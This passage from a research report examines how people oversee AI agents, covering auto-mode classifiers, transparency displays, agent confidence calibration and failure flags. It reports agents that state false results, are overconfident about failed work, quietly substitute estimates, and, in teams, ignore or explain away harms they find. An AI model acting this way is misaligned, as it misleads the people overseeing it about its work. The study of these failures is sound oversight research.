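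These requirements do not apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The Institute's *Article 14* says the article will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from December 2, 2027, and to high-risk systems connected to regulated products under Annex I from August 2, 2028. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit the requirements for some of these products if other EU law protects people at least as well. Being an agent does not by itself make a system high-risk, so many coding and shopping agents will probably fall outside Article 14.

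### What remains for people

By November 12, 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many users will therefore never see most of the prompts that caused approval fatigue. They still have to decide what the agent should do and what it may access, handle the cases the classifier returns to them, and judge whether the agent did the work properly.

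Some users keep certain approvals for themselves. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode but personally checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are marketing interviews, so they are better evidence of what people choose to check than of how well they check it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

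People may give each request more attention when there are fewer of them, and Claude Code users already reject plans far more often than individual commands. But people may also know less about the work when a request arrives. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. When the system calls a user after 20 blocked actions, the user is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator responding to an alarm, and needs to know what the agent was trying to do, what the classifier blocked and what has already changed.

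People also need to check a sample of the actions the classifier allowed, which requires a record of those actions. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.

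## Does showing more help people catch errors?

Permission prompts that display only a raw command show users very little, so their poor results don't settle whether the first view is right. Its supporters predict that operators who see an agent's plans, reasons and forecasts will stop more failing runs without stopping more sound ones. Human-factors researchers have tested similar predictions for more than a decade, often with students choosing vehicles for simulated military missions. More recently, Microsoft researchers have studied people who review the work of language-model agents. In both groups of studies, showing people more tends to help them accept good work, but there is much less evidence that it helps them catch bad work.

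### The pooled results

Van de Merwe and colleagues grouped their 17 experiments by what people had to do. In six, people judged proposals, such as a plan to divert an aircraft. Transparency tended to improve these decisions without adding to the workload, and no experiment found that it made them less accurate. In five others, people who supervised automation and could step in also tended to do better with more transparency. In the remaining six, people only watched, and the results were unclear, partly because most of these experiments didn't measure performance. This gap matters because the operator of a long-running agent may mostly watch.

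*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, showing the automation's activity next to the components it controlled helped operators respond faster and detect more deviations. In the third, an agent started up the whole plant, and operators with separate displays of its activity detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the extra displays drew their attention. The third experiment is the closest of the three to supervising a language-model agent, whose trace often appears in a separate panel from its work.

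Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results into one estimate because the studies reported their statistics differently. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) does give pooled estimates.

Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, gives the main figures as effect sizes, which measure a difference in standard deviations. Transparency changed the error rate by −0.99. Roughly speaking, the average person with more transparency made fewer errors than 84% of people with less. But the benefit depended on whether the automation was working:

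| Situation | Change in error rate | Change in dependence on the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | −1.02 | +0.22 |
| After the automation failed | −0.44 | +0.92 |

People still made fewer errors after a failure, but the gain was less than half as large, and their dependence on the automation rose much more. Operators are there mainly to deal with failures, so the second row matters most to them.

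Even the overall gain is less certain than −0.99 suggests. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This doesn't refute Sargent and colleagues, because ten studies with varied results may be too few to reveal a real benefit. But it suggests that the answer depends on which experiments the analyst includes.

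### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Most automated advice is right, so people can often improve their score simply by agreeing more. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 good and 20 bad, and its designers try three ways of adding information to the display. The numbers are invented:

| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
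| Original | 70 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 83 | 1.5 |
| A | 76 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 89 | 2.0 |
| B | 78 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 89 | 2.1 |
| C | 70 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 89 | 2.8 |

All three new displays raise accuracy from 83% to 89%, but only display C helps people catch more errors. With display A, people make six fewer needless objections but catch no more bad advice. With display B, they accept nine pieces of bad advice instead of seven, even though accuracy and sensitivity (d′) both improve. Researchers therefore need to report decisions about good advice and bad advice separately, because neither accuracy nor d′ shows which kind improved.

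Researchers at the University of Western Australia and their colleagues have run a series of experiments that allow this comparison. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission. They compare travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover each vehicle, and adjust for conditions such as rain. An automated aid called the Recommender suggests a vehicle, but it sometimes leaves out one of these conditions or miscalculates its effect. With low transparency, participants see how much weight the Recommender gives to each factor. With high transparency, which roughly covers all three levels of the SAT model, they also see its calculations. If it has left out the rain, the rain symbol is missing from its chart.

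*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of six of these experiments. High transparency raised sensitivity, and people accepted more good advice, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the system more. But they did not reject significantly more bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the Recommender. This pattern is closest to display A.

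Some results look more like display B. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) notes that in some earlier experiments, people rejected bad advice less often when transparency increased. One possible reason is that a detailed explanation makes checking seem less necessary. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found that people given more transparency checked the automation less and were no more accurate.

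The effect of transparency also seems to depend on how reliable the automation is. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people a Recommender that was right either 65% or 90% of the time, with either medium or high transparency. To count as correctly accepting good advice, participants also had to judge whether the information behind it was accurate. They correctly accepted good advice 88% of the time with medium transparency and 94% with high transparency. The gain came mainly from people using the less reliable Recommender, who rejected too much good advice when transparency was medium.

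Transparency did not help people reject bad advice. With high transparency, people rejected 76% of the bad advice from the less reliable Recommender and 65% from the more reliable one. This is consistent with Endsley's automation conundrum, in which people who repeatedly see a system succeed stop expecting it to fail. The difference is only suggestive, because the experiment did not establish that the effect of reliability differed between the two levels of transparency. Still, people with high transparency had enough information to find the errors, and they missed about a third of them when the system was usually right.

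These experiments also measure acceptance of good advice more precisely than rejection of bad advice. In a typical block of 50 missions with an 80% reliable Recommender, each person sees 40 good recommendations and only 10 bad ones, so a modest improvement in rejecting bad advice could go unnoticed. Still, pooling six experiments did not reveal an improvement, which is evidence against one.

### Letting people choose how much to see

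People may ignore an explanation they didn't ask for, so Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether they would use it better if they chose when to see it. In the first of two experiments, 73 students each completed 150 missions: 50 with low transparency, 50 with high transparency, and 50 where they could choose. Before each mission, they had six seconds to look at the situation and then rated its difficulty. They could earn a bonus for good decisions, and mistakes reduced it more on missions labeled "high risk."

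When students could choose, they selected high transparency for 39% of missions. Twelve students never selected it and four always did. The missions they selected it for had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. But students chose it about as often for low-risk missions (37%) as for high-risk ones (40%). An operator who asks for details only when a task looks hard may overlook an easy task where a mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, would do serious damage.

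Letting students choose the level of transparency did not improve their decisions. They accepted 88% of good advice with low transparency, 92% with high transparency and 91% when they could choose. The three conditions did not reliably differ in how much bad advice students rejected or in how well they told good advice from bad overall, but high transparency and choice both made students more inclined to agree with the advice.

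Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the preview, or mixing low and high transparency across missions, had weakened the usual benefits, so they removed both in a second experiment with 88 students. Students selected high transparency for 43% of missions, and having the choice again did not improve their accuracy. Students who had high transparency throughout a block decided faster than those with low transparency and accepted more good advice, but they still did not reject more bad advice. In the last third of the session, high transparency also improved overall sensitivity compared with low transparency. People may therefore need practice to use an explanation well, and short studies of new users could underestimate its value.

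### Taking the recommendation away

Another possibility is that the recommendation itself discourages scrutiny, and that people would read the same information more carefully if they had to decide for themselves. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, 142 students received no additional information, a medium amount or a high amount. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Those with additional information also had to say whether it was accurate.

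Students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. The Recommender was right in 82.5% of missions, so students with its help did better than either did alone. Students identified inaccurate information slightly better without recommendations (94% compared with 93%). This difference was statistically significant but too small to justify removing a useful recommendation.

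The additional information improved the choice of vehicle when students also had a recommendation, but made no significant difference when they did not. Gegoff and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The direct test of whether explanations help only alongside recommendations was not significant, so these results do not establish that they do.

The amount of information mattered less than how usable it was. Students took an average of 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision with no additional information, 19.9 seconds with a medium amount and 15.7 seconds with a high amount. The medium display showed only the final score for each factor, while the high display also showed how the system had calculated it. A student who doubted a final score could probably check it more quickly when the calculation was on the screen. An agent that reports a total of 1,240 euros may likewise be harder to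 check than one that also lists the five invoices it added.

### Time, warnings and context

Displays don't help much if people lack time to use them. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to decide. Transparency improved their accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display, but it did not make them more accurate. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, transparency had no measurable effect on how people gathered information about ships or how accurately they chose among them.

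People may benefit more from seeing the situation before they see the system's proposal. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked participants to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Some first saw the positions of satellites, the local weather and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere, while others went straight to the proposed trajectory. Everyone recorded an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

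Two studies had 90 participants each. The AI was always right in the first study. In the second, it was right 60% of the time and failed under a particular condition that participants didn't know about. People who saw the context first made better initial and final decisions and were better at telling where the AI would go wrong. Seeing the context gives an operator a basis for disagreement that is independent of the AI's reasoning. For example, a user who has looked at a museum's opening hours can recognize a bad booking even if the agent's explanation is persuasive.

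### What people miss in an agent's trace

A language-model agent's trace is much harder to judge than a chart comparing two vehicles. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could read the trace, watch the browser and intervene. Among attempts that finished without technical problems, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

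Most of the aquarium errors occurred because the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated one. This happened in six attempts. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three got to the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace showed three items in the cart when there were two, and the user believed it. Looking at the cart would have helped that user, but adding more detail to the same trace would not have.

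Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many checked the final answer instead. Those who noticed a problem did not always act on it. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study tested three shorter ways to present a finished run. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as linked boxes. The citation version explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. The specification listed what the answer had to satisfy, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed. The table shows how often people judged the agent's answer correctly:

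| Design | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who missed errors often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still carry one out badly, and a flowchart makes the sequence of steps more prominent than the details. The specification directs attention to whether the answer meets the request. However, the gap between 39% and 65% amounts to only six judgments, and some of it could reflect easier errors, because each design came with different tasks.

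### Faster and more confident

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant parts of the trace and the screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the runs had produced wrong answers. Participants could browse the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

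When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. This was a medium effect (Hedges' g = −0.65), but the study had so few people that the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.54 to 0.12, which means the new interface may have made no difference to speed.

Overall accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). People gave 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the old interface and 37 with the new one. The detailed results show where the two extra correct judgments came from:

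| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

These counts follow from the published percentages and averages. The new interface did not help people catch any more errors. The small gain came entirely from people accepting more correct answers, as in the vehicle experiments. Twelve people are too few to show that the interface can't help.

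People also became more confident when they missed an error. Their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). The confidence interval only just excluded zero, so the size of the increase is uncertain. If the increase is real, it could make errors harder to correct later, because someone who feels sure of an answer has less reason to look at it again.

The check marks may be partly responsible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations by hand, but based them on the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark. A user could read the requirement, see the check mark and follow the link to the agent's reasoning without finding any independent evidence. The first view would benefit most from displays that show the result itself, such as the contents of the cart or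 the source of a price, next to the agent's explanation.

The interface may help more in everyday use than it did in the study. Many participants solved the task themselves in the browser, which would reduce any difference between the interfaces, and several said they wouldn't make that effort for a low-stakes task in daily life. Participants also reviewed finished runs, and saving 41 seconds on a review helps an operator intervene only if the review starts before the harm is done.

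### Plans and rejections

People seem to look more closely at plans than at individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts.

But a rejection rate is not a detection rate. The share of plans that users reject depends on three things:

rejection rate = share faulty × share of faulty plans rejected + share sound × share of sound plans rejected

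Users can reject 39% of plans whether or not they can tell faulty plans from sound ones. Suppose 40% of plans are faulty, and users reject 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. These users are excellent reviewers, and they reject 36% + 3% = 39% of all plans. If instead 10% of plans are faulty and users reject 39% of both kinds, the overall rate is still 39%, even though these users can't tell the two kinds apart.

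The 3% figure for permission prompts is ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic's test with planted commands avoided this problem because every planted command was dangerous, so the share that testers refused was the share they caught. The 39% figure for plans comes from ordinary use, where nobody has independently checked which plans were faulty.

Users may also reject a plan that contains no error because they prefer a different approach, want to add something, or realize on reading the plan that they asked for the wrong thing. Participants in the first Microsoft study often changed their goals as they went, for instance by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu. Rejecting a plan for such reasons helps the agent do what the user wants, but it doesn't show that the user would notice a dangerous step. Users may also ask for plans mainly when a job is large or unclear, which would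 make plans more likely to need changes than single commands.

Research on plan previews gives some reason for caution. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), by He and colleagues, as finding that involving users in planning does not support appropriate trust. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' own aquarium task shows one limit of plan previews. The agent estimated the youth price only after it had failed to find one, so even a user who read the original plan carefully could have found nothing to object to. A revised plan that said "estimate the youth price" would have given the user another chance to object.

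### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would plant failures in live agent runs and randomly assign operators to different displays. One group would see only the agent's actions and results. Other groups would each see progressively more, first adding its plan, then its reasons, and then its assumptions and forecasts. Another group would see the plan alongside independent evidence, such as the actual cart or the original web page. Most runs should be free of failures, because people who expect a failure every other time will look much harder than they would at work. Operators should also have another task while the agent runs.

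The planted failures should be of three kinds. In the first, the agent misunderstands the request, so the error is visible in the plan. In the second, the plan is right but the agent makes a mistake while carrying it out. In the third, the agent's explanation repeats its mistake, as when the trace reported three items in the cart. The first view predicts that showing more will help operators catch many more misunderstandings, but few or no more failures of the third kind unless they also see independent evidence. An average over all three kinds could hide both results.

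Researchers would record the shares of failing and sound runs that operators stop, and whether each correct stop came within the intervention window. They would need far more people than the Microsoft studies had. Suppose operators catch 54% of failures with the basic display, as participants did in the third study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 70%, researchers would need about 140 people per display, each facing one planted failure.

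If operators with more information stopped more of the failing runs in time, without stopping more of the sound ones, the first view's central claim would be right. If they only stopped fewer sound runs, transparency would still save time and prevent unnecessary interruptions, but developers could not rely on it to help operators catch failures they would otherwise miss.

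## Do agents know when they are going wrong, and does saying so help?

The second view, in which agents speak up when they are unsure, works only if their doubts coincide with their failures and people make better decisions after hearing those doubts. Recent studies have measured how well agents' confidence matches their results. Most evidence on how people respond comes from older kinds of automation, such as cockpit aids and alarms.

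### How well confidence tracks success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 software tasks that typically required changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that each attempt would succeed. It could read the project's files but couldn't run the tests.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate after the run |
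|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

All three models were far too optimistic about finished work. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts put it below 30%. Overestimating success is the worse error for an operator who is waiting for a warning.

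The estimates fell about as much during runs that went on to succeed as during runs that failed, so the decline doesn't show that the agents were noticing trouble. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on successful runs than on failed ones. An operator who treated its low estimates as a warning would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

AUROC is a common measure of how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Like d′, AUROC measures sensitivity, but it doesn't require a cutoff. Kaddour and colleagues found scores between 0.49 and 0.64 during the runs and between 0.51 and 0.58 afterward. These scores give little support to an alarm based on the agent's own confidence, though they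 are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for their confidence after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. It was therefore most informative early in the run.

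Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The models could complete about half of them. Their choices were roughly rational given how likely they thought they were to succeed, but those estimates were too high and stayed above 50% even after repeated failures. An agent this optimistic would ask for help too rarely even if it applied the asking rule perfectly.

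### Doubts that come too late

Confidence can be much more informative at the end of a run than halfway through. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on hard questions, most of which required long web searches. The final stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, including several based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

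One reason is that agents often change direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence was between 55% and 70% while it tried four searches, and rose to 95% after it found the right person. The early ratings applied to searches that it soon abandoned. On one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average run had more than eight.

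These results make it hard to set an alarm. Flagging every run whose confidence is below 80% at the halfway point would catch 62% of failing runs, and 68% of the flags would be correct. But 62% of all runs failed, so random flags would be correct nearly as often. Waiting until the end and flagging runs with confidence below 90% would catch 76% of failing runs, and 88% of the flags would be correct.

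In web research, a late warning is still useful because the agent has mostly just read pages. Li and colleagues found that restarting a finished run when confidence was low gave more correct answers than pausing to rethink whenever confidence dropped during the run, for a similar number of steps. Restarting is harder when an agent has already emailed 300 customers.

Agents' confidence halfway through a task was more informative when they worked by running commands on a computer, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models that Li and colleagues tested. They suggest that because commands leave lasting changes, agents switch approach less often, so their early confidence is more closely related to the final result. If this holds more widely, early warnings may work best on tasks where actions have lasting effects, which is where operators most need them.

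How well agents can tell when they are going wrong probably also depends on the evidence available to them. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the second agents judged a finished change without testing it and did little better than chance. Agents that could see the results of their own commands reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 by the end. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that giving agents more information reduced their overconfidence, while more reasoning had almost no effect. Barkan and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models predicted their own success no better than other models.

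Newer studies still find overconfidence. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) compared eight models' estimates of their progress on a physical task with their actual progress. The estimates were 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points too high in the later stages, and the models still overestimated the final result when the task ended. An operator who sees "90% complete" on such a system may have considerably more than 10% of the work left to do or fix.

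### Getting a better signal

One simple improvement is to have the reviewing agent look for bugs before it estimates the chance of success. When Kaddour and colleagues did this, the share of failed attempts that the agent rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. In one of the failed attempts, an ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still omit the missing field, and gave the fix 25%.

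The bug-hunting reviews cost about twice as much, and their effect varied by model. They lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, which improved calibration but didn't help GPT tell good work from bad. Rescaling the original estimates would have improved calibration more. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failed attempts than for successful ones, which is what an operator needs, but the sample was too small to establish that difference.

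*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticizing it. It recommends using stated confidence to rank cases, but not treating the numbers as probabilities until someone has recalibrated them. An operator with time to review five of twenty finished runs could pick the five where the agent reported the least confidence, without trusting the percentages themselves.

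Developers can also train agents to predict their own failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model state at each step how likely it was to complete the whole task. The main training reward for confidence was

reward = 1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent succeeds half the time and always says "90%", it earns 0.99 when it succeeds and 0.19 when it fails, or 0.59 on average. If it says "50%", it always earns 0.75. The agent therefore does best by reporting its true chance of success.

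In simulated household tasks, training reduced the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to less than 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks. Most of the improvement came from the agent recognizing, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. The agent had more trouble distinguishing a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Such an agent could help an operator decide which jobs not to delegate, but it would be less useful for warning that a job within its abilities had started to go wrong.

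### Errors that agents fix themselves

Even a correct warning can be unnecessary, because the agent may fix the error itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that used websites and desktop programs. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs. The agents fixed 725 of these errors without help. In 553 cases they first showed some sign of recognizing the problem, such as acknowledging it or taking a targeted corrective step. In the other 172, they showed no such sign, and the error disappeared as they carried on.

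A system that flagged every error immediately would therefore have interrupted the operator unnecessarily about half the time. On the desktop and browser tasks, where agents fixed 659 of 1,202 errors, the median repair took two steps. If the repairs without recorded times were similar, waiting two steps before raising a flag would have removed at least 330 flags and increased the share that concerned errors the agents did not fix from 45% to at least 62%.

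The delay is safe only if the next two steps are reversible. Duan and colleagues count an error as fixed once the agent has removed either the error or the obstacle it created for the task, but the error may have done harm before then.

Waiting indefinitely doesn't work either. Some repairs took dozens of steps, and the longest took 78. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, but 18% of those in which they fixed only some, about the same as when they fixed none. A system could wait a few steps after each error, then flag it if the agent hasn't fixed it, even if the agent has fixed others.

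Duan and colleagues also built a system that predicts, as soon as an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it. In runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system identified 64% of the errors that the agent did not go on to fix, and it was correct 72% of the time when it predicted that an error would go unfixed. They did not test whether acting on these predictions helped. The system also started from errors that people and models had already identified in the recorded runs, whereas a live monitor would have to find them first.

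The runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, all now old. On the desktop and browser tasks, Sonnet 4.5 fixed 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46%. If current models recover more often still, immediate flags would be even less useful than these figures suggest. But the errors they don't fix may also be harder to notice, and a dataset of older runs can't show whether they are.

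### When agents work in teams

An agent may notice a problem and still not report it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance safety and cost.

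When agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview worked in teams, the programs they wrote caught a 59 percentage point smaller share of the sepsis cases than programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone, or from the team's behavior on a different task.

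Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and found that agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, so they discovered fewer of its failures. When they did discover one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviors explained much less of the difference on the news task.

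On the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the instructions emphasized safety. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not close it either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file. The specification alone did not lead to more testing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious.

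This study measured the programs that teams produced, not whether any agent warned a person. But it suggests that better calibration won't be enough if no agent's job includes reporting problems. Operators could make one agent responsible for testing the combined result and reporting any problems.

### What people do with a confidence label

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested confidence labels in the vehicle-selection task described earlier. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions with a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students saw each recommendation labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate.

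| Label | Advice that was right | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 90% | 91% | 64% |
| Somewhat confident | 60% | 87% | 74% |
| None (the other students) | 75% | 88% | 73% |

The students clearly paid attention to the labels. When confidence was lower, they took longer and rejected more bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice. They had become more inclined to reject advice in general, but hardly better at telling good advice from bad. Overall, students with labels accepted 89% of the good advice and rejected 72% of the bad advice, almost the same as students without them.

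Tatasciore and colleagues hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to study the Recommender's explanation more carefully. If it did, the labels should have helped most when the explanation was detailed, but the researchers found no evidence of this.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit. In their second experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions with the help of an automated adviser, and half of them saw a rating of its confidence in each recommendation. The ratings made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice or how safely they steered. When the advice was wrong, students who saw the ratings followed it 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

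The ratings ranged only from 65% to 80%, although the advice was right 59% of the time on the hardest problems and always right on the easiest. Students may also have learned little from the ratings that they couldn't see for themselves, since students in both groups followed the advice less often on harder problems.

An older experiment with pilots had a more encouraging result. *Supporting trust calibration* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Some pilots saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, while others knew only its overall reliability. Tatasciore and colleagues report that pilots with the confidence display were less likely to follow bad advice. However, many of them always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

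### Why the results differ

That policy was crude but effective, because the aid's advice was right 89% of the time when it was labeled high-confidence and only 25% of the time when it was labeled low-confidence. A pilot who had no time to check could follow the high-confidence advice and reject the low-confidence advice. The labels in the student experiments didn't allow this. Even the Recommender's "somewhat confident" advice was right 60% of the time, so the label gave students a reason to look more closely, but a student who couldn't check the advice should still have accepted it.

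Students in the vehicle experiment also had no other tasks. They had 25 seconds for each mission and typically needed about 11, so they could examine every recommendation. A label that tells people where to look is most useful when they can't examine everything.

Studies of graded alarms, which separate probable problems from possible ones, support this explanation. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, Wiczorek and Manzey found that these alarms had benefits over yes-or-no alarms when people had to do another task at the same time. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, say that three-stage alarms can reduce the performance problems caused by yes-or-no alarms. By contrast, Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit when people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots with help from an aid that reported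 its certainty in various numerical forms.

The studies also differ in other ways, including the participants' expertise and what the control group knew, so these explanations are tentative. An experiment could test them by giving the same people informative and uninformative labels, with and without a second task.

Operators of language-model agents are often busy with something else, so graded flags should help them more than labels helped the students. But the flags must also be informative. In the web-research tests by Li and colleagues, runs with less than 80% confidence at the halfway point were only slightly more likely to fail than the average run, so a busy operator would have little reason to treat them differently. Runs that ended with confidence below 90% failed 88% of the time, which is a good reason to rerun them or check their answers.

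### Rare errors and ignored flags

Even a good detector can raise mostly false flags, because harmful steps are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, 5 of them harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful steps but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. On average, it raises 4.5 real flags and about 50 false ones, so about 8% of its flags are real.

In general, if a fraction b of steps are harmful, the detector's hit rate is h and its false-alarm rate is f, then

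share of flags that are real = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

The false-alarm rate makes a large difference, and so does the number of harmful steps:

| Harmful steps per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 47% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 50.0 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.9 | 5.0 | 15% |

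Catching all 5 harmful steps in the first row would raise the share of flags that are real only from 8% to 9%, while reducing the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 47%. The second, longer review in Claude Code's auto mode is also meant to reduce false alarms.

The table also shows that if an agent takes one harmful step per 1,000 instead of five and its detector stays the same, the operator receives almost as many flags, but far fewer of them are real. A developer who releases a better agent may therefore need a better detector to keep the flags as credible as before.

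Other fields have had this problem for decades. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* notes that well over half of the alerts from some air traffic control systems may be false, because real conflicts are rare and designers want to miss as few as possible. It distinguishes compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't). A very sensitive alarm tends to increase reliance and reduce compliance.

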